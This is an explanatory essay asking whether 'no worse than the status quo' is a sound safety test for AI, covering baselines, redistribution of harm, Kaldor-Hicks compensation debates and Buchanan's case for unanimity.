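# Is "No Worse than the Status Quo" a Sound Safety Criterion for AI?

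## What the criterion says and what it compares

A relative criterion is a safety test that a new system passes if it does no worse than a baseline, which is the system, policy or state of affairs that evaluators compare it with. Such tests have long been used in transport and medicine, and AI developers and regulators now use them widely. They compare an automated car with human drivers, a diagnostic tool with dermatologists, or a new language model with its previous release. The baseline is often the status quo, meaning whatever exists or is done now. The incumbent is the particular process, product or model that the new system would replace.

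Under an absolute criterion, by contrast, a system passes only if its risk stays below a fixed level, regardless of what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two examples. American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, rarely set limits in this form. Many rely instead on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to its baseline.

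Relative tests are attractive because rejecting a system that is safer than the current one leaves people exposed to the current one's greater risks. They also have two weaknesses, lock-in and hidden redistribution. In lock-in, a test can preserve a harm because the baseline already contains it. In hidden redistribution, a lower total can hide harm shifting from some people to others.

### Five choices

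"No worse than" is an incomplete instruction. Before anyone can apply it, someone has to choose a baseline, a measure of harm, a unit, a margin and a level of confidence. Written out, the test is:

R(new) − R(baseline) ≤ δ, with confidence of at least α

Here R is the chosen measure of harm for the chosen unit, δ is the margin by which the new system may be worse and still pass, and α is how sure the evaluator must be that the inequality holds.

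The baseline is hard to pin down because the status quo can be defined in several ways. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies by the research organisation GovAI, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a company's own previous model among the possible baselines. Even once chosen, a baseline is partly hypothetical. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) uses a counterfactual baseline, the output the old process would have produced on the same case. Its comparison therefore needs a declared population of recurring cases and does not automatically extend to a one-off engineering decision.

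A poor measure of harm can make the comparison worthless. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a skin cancer app whose maker claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. Judged by accuracy alone, that useless program might pass as no worse than a dermatologist, because accuracy gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that AI safety should cover all harms from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy. On that view, comparing only crashes or deaths is just part of a safety test. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that evaluators should state added risk as an amount, not a percentage, since a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks kills far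 more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

The unit of comparison can be the whole population, each group within it, or each individual. Much of the disagreement about relative criteria is about which unit to use, and the conclusions of the worked cases below depend on that choice.

A pilot in government procurement shows how the margin and the confidence level work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares two human reviewers of tenders with a pair in which a language model replaced one of the humans. Inconsistency between the two reviewers averaged 3.0% for the human pair and 2.8% for the mixed pair on 200 synthetic tenders, a difference of −0.2 percentage points. The new arrangement passed with a margin of 5% and a confidence level of 0.95.

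The pass is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The test measures inconsistency rather than harm, and two reviewers who share a prejudice can agree perfectly. The margin is also larger than the human baseline rate. If it applies to the difference, the mixed pair could have reached 8%, more than two and a half times the human rate, and still passed. At one point Lee and colleagues instead compare the 2.8% directly with the 5%, which makes the margin a fixed ceiling. The sample is also small. If inconsistency is a simple share of cases and the two results are independent, chance alone could move the difference by roughly 3 points either way, so the data would satisfy a margin of 5 points but not a margin of 1.

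### Totals, groups and individuals

Two terms from welfare economics help to describe who gains and who loses from a change. A Pareto improvement, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is a change whose winners could compensate its losers and still gain. The winners don't have to pay, so some people may end up worse off, and economists have long disputed whether compensation that nobody pays can justify a change.

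Suppose a process makes decisions about 1,000 people, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. Some decisions wrongly harm the person, for instance by denying a benefit to someone entitled to it, and every such error is equally bad. The table shows two proposals, one to replace a process of this kind and one to reform another.

| | Group A (800 people) | Group B (200 people) | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
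| Before the replacement | 10% = 80 | 10% = 20 | 100 |
| After the replacement | 5% = 40 | 20% = 40 | 80 |
| Before the reform | 5% = 40 | 30% = 60 | 100 |
| After the reform | 6% = 48 | 10% = 20 | 68 |

The replacement cuts total errors by a fifth but doubles the errors in group B. An evaluator who reports only the total, or the average rate (10% before, 8% after), will record an improvement and miss the shift in errors between the groups. If the same amount of money would compensate anyone for an error, the replacement is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the gain from 40 fewer errors in group A exceeds the loss from 20 more in group B. It is not a Pareto improvement, because it leaves group B worse off, which gives its members good reason to object.

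A natural remedy is a rule that no group may be made worse off. That rule blocks the replacement, but it also blocks the reform, because the reform would cause 8 more errors in group A even though it would spare 40 people in group B. Without the reform, each run of the process harms 32 more people than necessary. A new system that copied the old error rates, 5% for A and 30% for B, would pass whether the evaluator looked at the total or at each group. This is a clear case of lock-in, because the rule forbids any increase in group A's low rate but allows group B's high rate to continue.

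A margin can separate the two proposals. If each group may lose up to one percentage point, the reform passes because group A loses exactly one point, and the replacement still fails because group B loses ten. But the one-point figure doesn't follow from the idea of "no worse". Group A's one-point loss is a 20% increase in its harm, so an evaluator who allowed a 10% increase would reject the reform.

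A system can lower the rate of harm in every group and still harm people whom the old process would have treated correctly. Suppose a system that harms 5% of each group, 40 people in A and 10 in B, replaces the process that harms 10% of each. The total number of people harmed halves to 50. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the old process would have treated about 45 of those 50 people correctly. The change leaves nobody with a worse outcome only if the old process would also have harmed all 50. Whether it counts as a Pareto improvement therefore depends on whether "worse off" refers to risk or outcomes. If everyone in a group faces the same risk, the new system halves each person's chance of harm, even though about 45 people have worse outcomes when the errors are independent.

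Updates to language models produce this pattern on test questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted "negative flips", questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version got wrong. Between versions 2 and 2.5 of Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 9.2 percentage points, yet 45 of the 1,075 answers that had been right became wrong. One update of a model from the French company Mistral raised accuracy on harder problems by 1.8 points, but 248 of 449 formerly correct answers became wrong. These results show that an update can make many correct answers wrong even when it raises average accuracy. The models were small and mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the figures don't estimate how many people an AI update harms.

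Engineers can write the test at this level too. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a rule for model updates that limits the rate of negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, to zero or a fixed maximum. Such a rule is much harder to check for decisions about people, because it requires knowing what the old process would have decided for each person.

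### Comparing systems when the right answer is unknown

The practical case for relative tests starts from missing information. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a proposal from the Australian research agency CSIRO, begin with the observation that organisations often lack "ground truth", a record of the correct decision or the true outcome, for the new system and the incumbent alike. They distinguish four reasons:

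- The truth may be unknowable. No court can learn what a defendant held in custody would have done on bail.
- It may arrive late, as when fraud by an approved supplier surfaces years afterwards.
- It may cost too much. Three experts could each spend five hours on one research paper and reach a reliable verdict, but no conference could do that for every submission.
- Or an organisation may withhold it, for example by declining to track how accurate or fair its own reviewers are.

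The proposed method is to estimate only the difference in risk (risk under the new system minus risk under the baseline) across nine dimensions, including performance, security, fairness, privacy and cost.

An evaluator can measure the difference between two systems' error counts without knowing either count. Suppose two systems make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and agree on 940 of them. In those 940 cases they are both right or both wrong, so their errors cancel. In each of the other 60 cases exactly one system is wrong, so checking only those 60 gives the exact difference. If the new system is wrong in 25 and the old one in 35, the new system makes ten fewer errors. Each system's total remains unknown, because the 940 unchecked cases could contain 5 shared errors or 500.

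Chen and colleagues reserve such checks for critical or high-risk disagreements and otherwise rely on proxies. They measure how stable a system's answers are when a question is repeated or reworded, how well the system performs on benchmarks and in use, and how it fares against the other system in scored games, such as attempts at persuasion. These measures are easy to run and repeat, but a system that makes the same mistake every time looks very stable.

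MARIA's verdict resembles a Pareto test applied to dimensions of risk instead of people. One system dominates another if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, evaluators mark the two as incomparable. Chen and colleagues tried the early steps of the method on document review, with a language model replacing one of two human reviewers. Reviews became faster, but the human and the model generally agreed less than two humans did. The model also introduced new security weaknesses, such as exposure to instructions hidden in a document, and scores shifted mildly in ways that may favour large vendors. Chen and colleagues give no figures for these results. Under their rule, a faster process with new security weaknesses does not dominate the old one. An overall agreement score would also not show redistribution such as the shift towards large vendors.

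GovAI also considers it generally sensible to assess marginal risk, and notes that marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. But to use this easier measure, Chen and colleagues have to assume that the human process carries tolerable risk. They acknowledge that organisations accept existing processes because no major failure has occurred or because nobody has a better alternative.

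### Three meanings of "sound"

Calling a relative criterion sound can mean that any system that passes it is safe, that any system that fails it should be rejected, or only that it is a useful first screen. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others.

People do claim that passing is enough to establish safety. In one sample argument from Lee and colleagues, a developer infers that an updated language model is safe because it matches the safety scores of two predecessors, both in safe use for over a year. But a pass shows only that the new system's risk is at most R(baseline) + δ, so the inference also needs the premise that R(baseline) + δ is no greater than T, the highest acceptable risk. That premise is an absolute judgement about the baseline. A year of safe use gives it some support, although, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, past behaviour cannot guarantee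 future behaviour.

Without that premise the argument can go badly wrong. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the analogy of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of another equally careless laboratory does not excuse the first. Each would pass the test of being no worse than the other, yet each would have about an 11% chance of starting a pandemic in a year, and the chance that at least one did would be about 21% if their accidents are independent.

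The claim that failing the criterion is enough for rejection also has counterexamples. The reform above fails a strict group test but would still spare 32 people. A tool can also be worse than the best existing procedure and still help people whom that procedure does not reach. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a melanoma detector should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their check-ups. A lower standard may be appropriate if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, or sorts patients so that scarce specialists see the likeliest cancers first.

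The relative test can also serve more modestly as a first screen. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call comparison with existing approaches "a natural first step" after the evaluator has considered where and how the system will operate. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose trained parameters anyone can download, uses the comparison to decide how much further scrutiny a release needs. A model more capable than the best closed systems gets the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. Under the framework, even a favourable comparison is not conclusive, because a comparison made at release cannot establish how much harm the model will cause downstream.

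## Welfare economics on gains that could pay for losses

A Kaldor-Hicks improvement is a change whose winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Economists have argued since 1939 about what such a change is worth if they don't. They mostly had tariffs, taxes and bridges in mind, but a developer who calls a new system safer overall makes the same kind of claim, that a change is good because its gains outweigh its losses.

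### Why economists stopped adding up utility

Nineteenth-century utilitarians judged a policy that helped some people and hurt others by adding up everyone's utility, meaning their satisfaction or happiness. They thought utility could in principle be measured like weight. If Adam and Eve together had more of it under policy y than under policy x, then y was better for society. Allan Feldman's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, explains that most twentieth-century economists gave this up because nobody had found an accepted way to measure one person's utility or to put two people's utilities on a common scale. They kept only ordinal utility, which records whether a person prefers y to x but not how strongly.

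The change left economists with very little to say about policy. In 1938 Roy Harrod illustrated this with the Corn Laws, the restrictions on grain imports that Britain repealed in 1846. As the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* recounts, he argued that the community's gain from repeal exceeded the landlords' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins, the best-known critic of such comparisons, held that economists had no justification for that assumption, and so could not recommend even repeal without adding a moral judgement of their own.

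Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist could replace them with a thermometer of his own, but Hicks called that the method of "the prophet and the social reformer". The economist could also average the readings, but an average needs weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any one set, including equal weights. The remaining option was to look for changes that count as improvements whatever the weights. Pareto improvements meet that test, but Hicks conceded that no simple economic reform is a Pareto improvement, because every reform alters prices and every price change hurts either buyers or sellers.

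### The Corn Laws and the landlords

In a 1939 note, Kaldor offered a way round this. Suppose, using invented figures, that repeal was worth £10 million a year to people who bought bread and cost landlords £6 million. The government could tax the buyers £6 million and pay it to the landlords, leaving the landlords as well off as before and the buyers £4 million better off. Kaldor argued that this possibility is enough to establish the economic case for repeal. Nobody has to compare a landlord's disappointment with a labourer's relief, because each landlord decides what sum would make up for his own loss.

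Kaldor said that whether to compensate the landlords was "a political question" on which economists, as economists, could hardly give an opinion. He considered their fate "wholly irrelevant" to the argument for free trade, because free trade would still bring benefits even if the landlords were fully compensated.

Hicks adopted the criterion but worried more about the people who lost. He wrote that reformers had usually pushed their measures through without compensation, leaving "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not conclude that losers should always be paid, because he saw that as a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict and no principle is generally accepted. He advised considering each reform together with a plan for compensation and counting the plan's cost. Because taxes and payments also affect production, he expected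 to reject many reforms that promised only a small gain. His advice is stricter than the test now named after him, because it requires a workable way to pay losers that is still worth its cost.

### When each state beats the other

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky discovered that the compensation test can contradict itself. In the table below, the first number in each pair is Adam's utility and the second is Eve's. The numbers are ordinal, so a higher number means only that the person prefers that outcome to those with lower numbers, and Adam's numbers can't be compared with Eve's.

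| State | Utilities without transfers | Utilities that transfers could produce |
|---|---|---|
| x | (6, 2) | (3, 7) |
| y | (2, 6) | (7, 3) |

Suppose society moves from x, which is (6, 2), to y, which is (2, 6). Eve would gain and Adam would lose, but Eve could then hand over enough goods to bring them to (7, 3), which both prefer to x. So y passes the test against x. If society then considered moving back, Adam would gain and Eve would lose, but Adam could hand over enough to reach (3, 7), which both prefer to y. So x also passes the test against y. Anyone who followed the test would move back and forth between x and y endlessly.

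This can happen because the two states contain different totals of goods. In Scitovsky's example, the move raises the quantity of one good and lowers that of another. The goods available at x suit a division that favours Eve, but the actual division there favours Adam. The reverse is true at y.

Hicks proposed a second version of the test in 1940, which economists also use. Glick and Lozada (2021) explain the difference in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*. A change passes Kaldor's version if the winners could compensate the losers. It fails Hicks's version if the losers could pay the winners to give it up and still be better off than they would be after the change. In the example, Adam could do this at x by offering Eve (3, 7) in place of (2, 6), and Eve could do it at y by offering Adam (7, 3) in place of (6, 2). Every move therefore passes Kaldor's version but fails Hicks's.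 Requiring Hicks's version would by itself lock a society into whichever state it started in.

Scitovsky proposed a double test, under which state y is better than x only if y passes Kaldor's test against x and x fails it against y. This removes the contradiction, since neither state now beats the other. But the verdict still depends on how each state divides its goods, so either policy wins if only its supporters may add a transfer. For example, (7, 3), which is y after a transfer, beats x on the double test because both people prefer it to (6, 2) and no transfer at x could leave both better off than (7, 3). By the same reasoning, (3, 7), which is x after a transfer, beats y.

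In 1950 Paul Samuelson concluded that a comparison of policies has to cover every possible division. A state's utility frontier is the set of best combinations of utility that transfers could produce from it. Samuelson's criterion ranks y above x only if y's whole frontier lies outside x's, so that for any division at x some division at y is better for both people. The two frontiers in the example cross, so the criterion does not rank the two states. Samuelson also showed that a rise in real national income does not establish that the whole frontier has moved outwards.

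W. M. Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test can also be intransitive, meaning that a chain of improvements can end where it began. The states below form such a chain if the table lists every division that transfers allow.

| State | Utilities without transfers | Utilities that transfers could produce |
|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 7) | (8, 2) |
| q | (4, 4) | (2, 8) |
| r | (7, 1) | (5, 5) |

State q beats p, because both people prefer q's (2, 8) to p's (1, 7), and p offers nothing that both prefer to q's (4, 4). State r beats q, because both prefer r's (5, 5) to q's (4, 4), and q offers nothing that both prefer to r's (7, 1). But p also beats r, because both prefer p's (8, 2) to r's (7, 1), and r offers nothing that both prefer to p's (1, 7). Someone who compared each state only with the one before would record three improvements in a row and end up back at p. Samuelson's criterion cannot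 produce such a circle, because if one frontier lies outside a second, and the second lies outside a third, the first also lies outside the third. However, it leaves many pairs of policies unranked.

### Adding up gains in money

Analysts usually estimate each person's gain or loss in money and add up the results, rather than draw utility frontiers. One standard measure is the compensating variation, the most money a person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. For someone who loses, it is negative, and its size is the payment that would make up for the loss.

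A positive sum seems to prove that the winners could compensate the losers. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that it doesn't. Take a change that only shifts a fixed stock of goods from one efficient division to another. In an efficient division nobody can gain without someone else losing, so no compensation could make this change a Pareto improvement. Yet the money gains usually add up to more than zero. To see why, let p stand for the prices after the change. Each person's gain is the value of the new bundle of goods at prices p, minus the least spending at those prices that would restore the old level of satisfaction. The old bundle would restore it, but a cheaper one may do so too, because the person can switch towards goods that have become relatively cheap. Hence, for each person,

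gain ≥ p × (new bundle − old bundle)

and, for everyone together,

sum of gains ≥ p × (total goods after − total goods before) = 0

The same reasoning applies to moving back, with the old prices in place of the new ones, so the sum can be positive in both directions. Feldman cites later work by Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who found that this happens generally when relative prices change and people substitute one good for another. The problem disappears if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies normally assume. That assumption is reasonable for a footbridge but not for a technology that changes wages across the economy.

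Willingness to pay also depends on income. Suppose a change gives a rich customer a faster service and takes the service away from a poor one. The rich customer would pay up to $500 for the change, and the poor customer can spare only $100 to prevent it. Measured by willingness to pay, the change produces a net gain of $400, although the poor customer might have offered $600 if she had the rich customer's income. In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), Amartya Sen criticises this method for giving every dollar the same weight, whether its owner is rich or poor, and for giving no weight to changes in distribution.

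Read strictly, Kaldor's test depends on how much the poor customer would need to receive to accept the loss, and her income does not cap that amount. If she would need $800, the change fails by $300. Economic theory predicts some gap between what people would pay to avoid a loss and what they would accept as compensation for it, but Sen notes that surveys have found gaps much too large for the theory to explain easily. The result can therefore depend on which amount the analyst asks about. Wealth also influences what people would accept, since a poor person may accept a small sum for a serious harm because she needs the money. Glick and Lozada argue that every economic definition of efficiency favours people who are already wealthy, though to different extents. Their criticism fits this example best when analysts use willingness to pay.

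### Can a payment that nobody makes justify a loss?

Even a consistent version of the test would face a dilemma that Sen posed in 1979 and DeMartino describes in *Harming Irreparably*. If the winners fully compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and the compensation test is redundant. If they don't, it is hard to see why it matters that they could. Sen asked, "Even if the gainers could overcompensate the losers, why is that an improvement?"

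The first half leaves the test useful only for identifying, before anyone has paid, the changes that a payment could turn into Pareto improvements. Hicks meant people to use it in roughly this way. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, likewise thinks Kaldor's test is best understood as a test of economic efficiency. The second half is a stronger objection to treating a pass as permission to go ahead. James Buchanan, for one, wanted the losers' actual consent. Those who defend the test even when no one pays have given three main replies.

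One reply is that people should judge the Kaldor-Hicks test over a lifetime of policies. Someone who loses from cheaper timber this year gains from better roads next year, and nearly everyone comes out ahead after a long series of Kaldor-Hicks improvements. DeMartino quotes Deirdre McCloskey, who asks whether people would rather be born into a society that forbids every harmful innovation and stays at $3 a day, or one that allows innovation and reaches $137 a day.

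The argument depends heavily on who loses each time. Suppose each policy gives nine people in ten a gain of 2 and the tenth a loss of 8. After 50 such policies, the average gain is 50 per person. If the losers are chosen at random each time, just under 1% of people end up worse off than they started. If the same tenth of the population loses every time, each of them ends up 400 behind while everyone else is 100 ahead. The average is 50 in both cases, so an analyst who looked only at averages could not distinguish them.

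DeMartino argues that real losses often fail to meet the conditions this reply depends on, because they can be too large for later gains to offset and tend to fall on the same people. In the United States, he writes, investors and high earners gained from successive rounds of trade liberalisation, financial liberalisation and tax reform, while displaced workers generally failed to find equal wages elsewhere. This evidence is only suggestive, since inequality has many causes, and DeMartino himself offers it only as a prima facie case. He also objects, independently of these trends, that no sum of money can make up for some losses. Almost no father would think a payment made up for his child's death, and a long run of cheaper goods would not change that.

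McCloskey's comparison is also limited because much of the growth since 1800 went to people who were not alive when the earlier losses occurred. A defender can answer that later generations gained more than earlier ones lost, but that requires adding up welfare across different people, which Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid.

**Reversals are rare.** Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, reply to critics who would abandon cost-benefit analysis because of Scitovsky's discovery that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. They discuss an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. One person has two units of wheat and another has one unit of cotton. A project would leave the first with one unit of wheat and the second with two of cotton. Both people prefer one unit of each good to two units of either. The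 project passes the test because the second person could then give the first a unit of cotton, leaving the first better off than at the start and the second no worse off. Reversing the project also passes, because the first person could then give the second a unit of wheat, leaving the second better off than under the project and the first no worse off.

Just and colleagues answer that both states are wasteful. Growing cotton in place of one unit of wheat would improve on the first state without hurting anyone, and a matching switch would improve on the second. No reversal occurs between the two improved states. More generally, they prove that when the economy's productive possibilities stay fixed, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they grow richer. When technology changes, a reversal requires the new technology to expand what the economy can produce in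 some directions and shrink it in others. They argue that most new technology only expands it.

This is a good answer to the charge that cost-benefit analysis is entirely incoherent, but it is less complete than it looks. Their proof about inferior goods measures each person's gain as an amount of one good, with the quantity of the other held fixed. It therefore does not address Boadway's problem, which arises when analysts value gains at prices that the change itself has altered. Some AI systems also look like the exception. The language model in the Australian document-review trial, for example, made reviews faster but less secure. Just and colleagues would point out that such choices are rarely all-or-nothing. An organisation could send routine documents to the model and sensitive ones to human reviewers, which might work better than using either for everything. The reply also does not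 help people who lose from a change that is not reversible in Scitovsky's sense, because their complaint was not about consistency.

**Taxes can handle distribution.** The third reply is that analysts can focus on increasing total wealth and leave its distribution to others. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, argued that if another branch of government can deal with distributive justice, analysts may use the Kaldor-Hicks approach "with a good conscience".

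Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, objects that the distinction between creating value and redistributing it depends on the unit of measurement. Mary values her apple at 50 cents, John values it at a dollar, and he buys it for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple to John creates 50 cents of value, and the payment only redistributes value. Measured in apples, the 75 cents is worth three-quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary, so the payment creates three-quarters of an apple of value. Moving the apple creates none, since an apple is worth one apple to everybody. An economist measuring in money could recommend the transfer of the apple as efficient, and would have to approve it equally if John stole the apple. An economist measuring in apples would recommend the payment and treat the transfer of the apple as redistribution.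 Only the full exchange benefits both people in either unit.

Even if everyone agrees to count in money, the reply works only if the other branch of government does its part, and Hicks observed that historically it usually had not. Glick and Lozada (2025) make a similar complaint about the modern case for free trade. They argue that textbooks obscure lasting harm to workers with confident claims of net benefit, even though Hicks and Samuelson both later published retractions.

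### AI, wages and the smallest sufficient transfer

The question of compensating the landlords arises again with workers who lose from AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, July 2026) works out what compensation would require. In its model, one sector produces AI and another produces everything else. Substitutable workers, such as translators and customer-service staff, do tasks that AI can do equally well. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, build AI and are also useful elsewhere. A third group, including nurses and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. Every group supplies a fixed amount of labour, and in the basic version firms in both sectors compete.

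Once AI is productive enough to be worth using, a substitutable worker can earn no more than the price of the AI that does the same work. As AI improves, that price falls relative to other wages, and so does the worker's pay. Firms want complementary workers both to build AI and to work alongside it, so their wages grow faster than total output. Wages in the remaining group rise in line with output. In the model, substitutable workers move to other tasks and earn less, but nobody becomes unemployed.

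Jackson and Kanik leave the group whose wages follow output out of their tax analysis. One of their simulations assumes that there are equal numbers of substitutable and complementary workers, that both are equally important in ordinary production, and that only complementary workers build AI. Their formulas then give a substitutable wage of 0.5/√A and a complementary wage of 0.5√A, where A is the productivity of AI and equals 1 when firms first adopt it. Output is the sum of the two wages. The last column below gives the lowest tax on complementary wages that would restore substitutable workers to their original 0.50.

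| AI productivity | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Output | Smallest sufficient tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 22% |

When productivity reaches 4, output has grown by a quarter and substitutable workers have lost half their pay. A 25% tax on complementary wages raises 0.25, exactly enough to make up the loss, and leaves complementary workers with 0.75, 50% more than they started with. The transfer turns AI from a Kaldor-Hicks improvement that halves one group's income into a Pareto improvement.

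The required tax rate peaks at that point and then declines, because complementary wages grow faster than the shortfall. The amount of money transferred keeps rising, from 0.25 at a productivity of 4 to 0.33 at 9. The more generous aim of giving both groups an equal share of the growth needs a tax of 37.5% at a productivity of 4 and 44% at 9, and that rate never falls. The baseline matters here as much as in any safety test, because the required rate eventually falls if substitutable workers are compensated relative to their old wage but keeps rising if they are compensated relative to their old share of output.

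Retraining would not replace the transfer. During the transition, the ratio between the two wages depends on how productive AI is and how firms make it, not on how many workers there are of each kind. A translator who becomes an engineer earns the higher wage, but the switch does not raise the pay of those who remain translators.

Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls AI production. It restricts supply, which slows the fall in substitutable workers' wages and the growth of output. A tax on its profits cannot fund the compensation at first, because profits start near zero while wage losses begin at once. In the simulation with the same settings, profits cover the shortfall only when productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, complementary workers would have to contribute too.

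These results show that compensation is affordable under favourable assumptions. The most important assumption is that the supply of labour is fixed, so taxes discourage nobody from working. Hicks's warning about the cost of compensation applies here. At a productivity of 2, the net gain in output is only 0.06, while substitutable workers need 0.15 in compensation. If collecting and paying out that 0.15 destroyed more than 0.06 of output, the winners could no longer compensate the losers and still gain. The model also leaves out the cost of changing jobs, which would add to workers' losses, and the new kinds of work that AI may create, which could reduce them. Finally, it treats an equal income as full compensation for a lost career, which DeMartino would not accept.

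### What a "better in total" safety claim inherits

A count of harms avoids some of these problems. Deaths and wrong decisions are easier to compare across people than satisfaction is, and a count does not give more weight to a rich victim. But adding up harms still requires weights. A developer who reports 80 errors instead of 100 has treated every error as equally bad, and Hicks called equal weighting one choice among many. Most people would accept equal weights for deaths, but they are harder to defend for wrongly refused benefits, since the same refusal may inconvenience one family and leave another without food. Valuing each error by what the family would pay to avoid it would make this problem worse, because the family left without food can pay less.

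The idea of compensation fails when the harm is death, because nobody can compensate the victims afterwards. Suppose a new system would kill 80 people a year where the old one killed 100, and some of the 80 would have lived under the old system. The developer could argue that fewer deaths are better whoever dies. That is a reasonable moral position, but it relies on the utilitarian adding of gains and losses that compensation tests were meant to replace. The developer could instead claim a Pareto improvement in risk, but that requires evidence about the risk to each kind of person, which the total number of deaths does not provide. If the risk fell for passengers and rose for pedestrians, the developer would have to say what the pedestrians receive in return and who provides it.

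The debate also applies to how evaluators combine a system's different effects. MARIA's dominance rule resembles Samuelson's criterion and also leaves some pairs unranked. A single weighted score always gives an answer, but Boadway's result is a reason to fix the weights before the comparison. If evaluators take the weights from people who have already adapted to the new system, it may look better for that reason alone, whereas weights from people adapted to the old system might have favored the old one.

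AI developers could check the claim that losses even out, because they replace their systems often. There is reason to doubt the claim in their case, since a group that one version serves badly because the training data contains few examples of its members may well fare badly under the next version for the same reason. Comparing each release only with the previous one would not reveal this, and the average over all users could rise every time. A running record of each group's gains and losses across releases would show whether the same groups keep losing.

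## Political theory on whether the status quo deserves a privilege

The economist James Buchanan built a political theory on the demand that the losers from a change actually consent to it. His theory is the most fully developed defence of a rule that no change may leave anyone worse off. Critics have complained since the 1960s that such a rule protects whoever is already ahead.

### Starting from here

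Buchanan (1975) argued in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, that reformers always choose between what exists and something that might replace it, so "we start from here". He held that even if the existing rules are bad and nobody ever agreed to them, people should evaluate them as if they had come from a contract, and should change basic rights only by agreement. He asked anyone who wanted to impose a better arrangement who would impose it and where that person's right to do so came from.

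Buchanan's demand for agreement follows from his view that individuals are the only source of value, which Viktor Vanberg (2026) explains in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*. On this view, an expert has no outside standard for judging one society better than another. A trade counts as an improvement because both sides accept it, and the political counterpart of a voluntary trade is a unanimous vote.

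Kaldor asked only whether the winners could pay the losers. Buchanan insisted that they actually pay, for two reasons that Munger and Vanberg (2021) set out in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*. First, he thought preferences take shape only in the act of choosing, so an economist has nothing to measure beforehand. Second, even if preferences exist beforehand, outsiders can only guess at them. An economist who says that £6 million would satisfy the landlords is stating a hypothesis, and the way to test it is to offer them the money.

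Compensating privileged people for what they lose in a reform can be expensive. *Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al* accepts that reformers must offer them the present value of the income they expect to give up, and must make the promise credible. If a licence brings its holder £10 million a year for ever and the interest rate is 5%, its present value is £200 million.

Under a unanimity rule, people also have a reason to hold out for more than they would lose. Suppose a reform gives its supporters £100 and costs ten other people £5 each. Fully compensating the ten takes £50, which leaves the supporters £50 better off. But each of the ten can block the reform, so each can demand that remaining £50 on top of their £5. If all of them do, their demands add up to £550. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that the reform would have hurt the person who refused.

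In *The Rule of Unanimity* (1962), a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and his co-author Gordon Tullock wrote that people would always choose unanimity if reaching decisions took no time or effort, and that the time and effort of bargaining are the only good reason to depart from it. They proposed requiring unanimity for the choice of rules but not for each decision under them. People choosing a rule that will last for decades can't tell whether they will be in the majority or the minority on later questions, so each has a reason to pick rules that would work well for anyone. Georg Vanberg (2021), in *A Square Peg in a Round Hole*, expects people behind this "veil of uncertainty" to agree unanimously not to require unanimity in everyday politics, because it is too cumbersome.

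Applied to safety, Buchanan's approach would require that everyone affected could have accepted the approval rule before knowing whom the next system would hurt. An individual system could still leave some people worse off. Even a rule based only on total harm might pass, provided that nobody could predict the losers. But a group that past systems have repeatedly served badly can predict them quite well, so it has little reason to accept such a rule.

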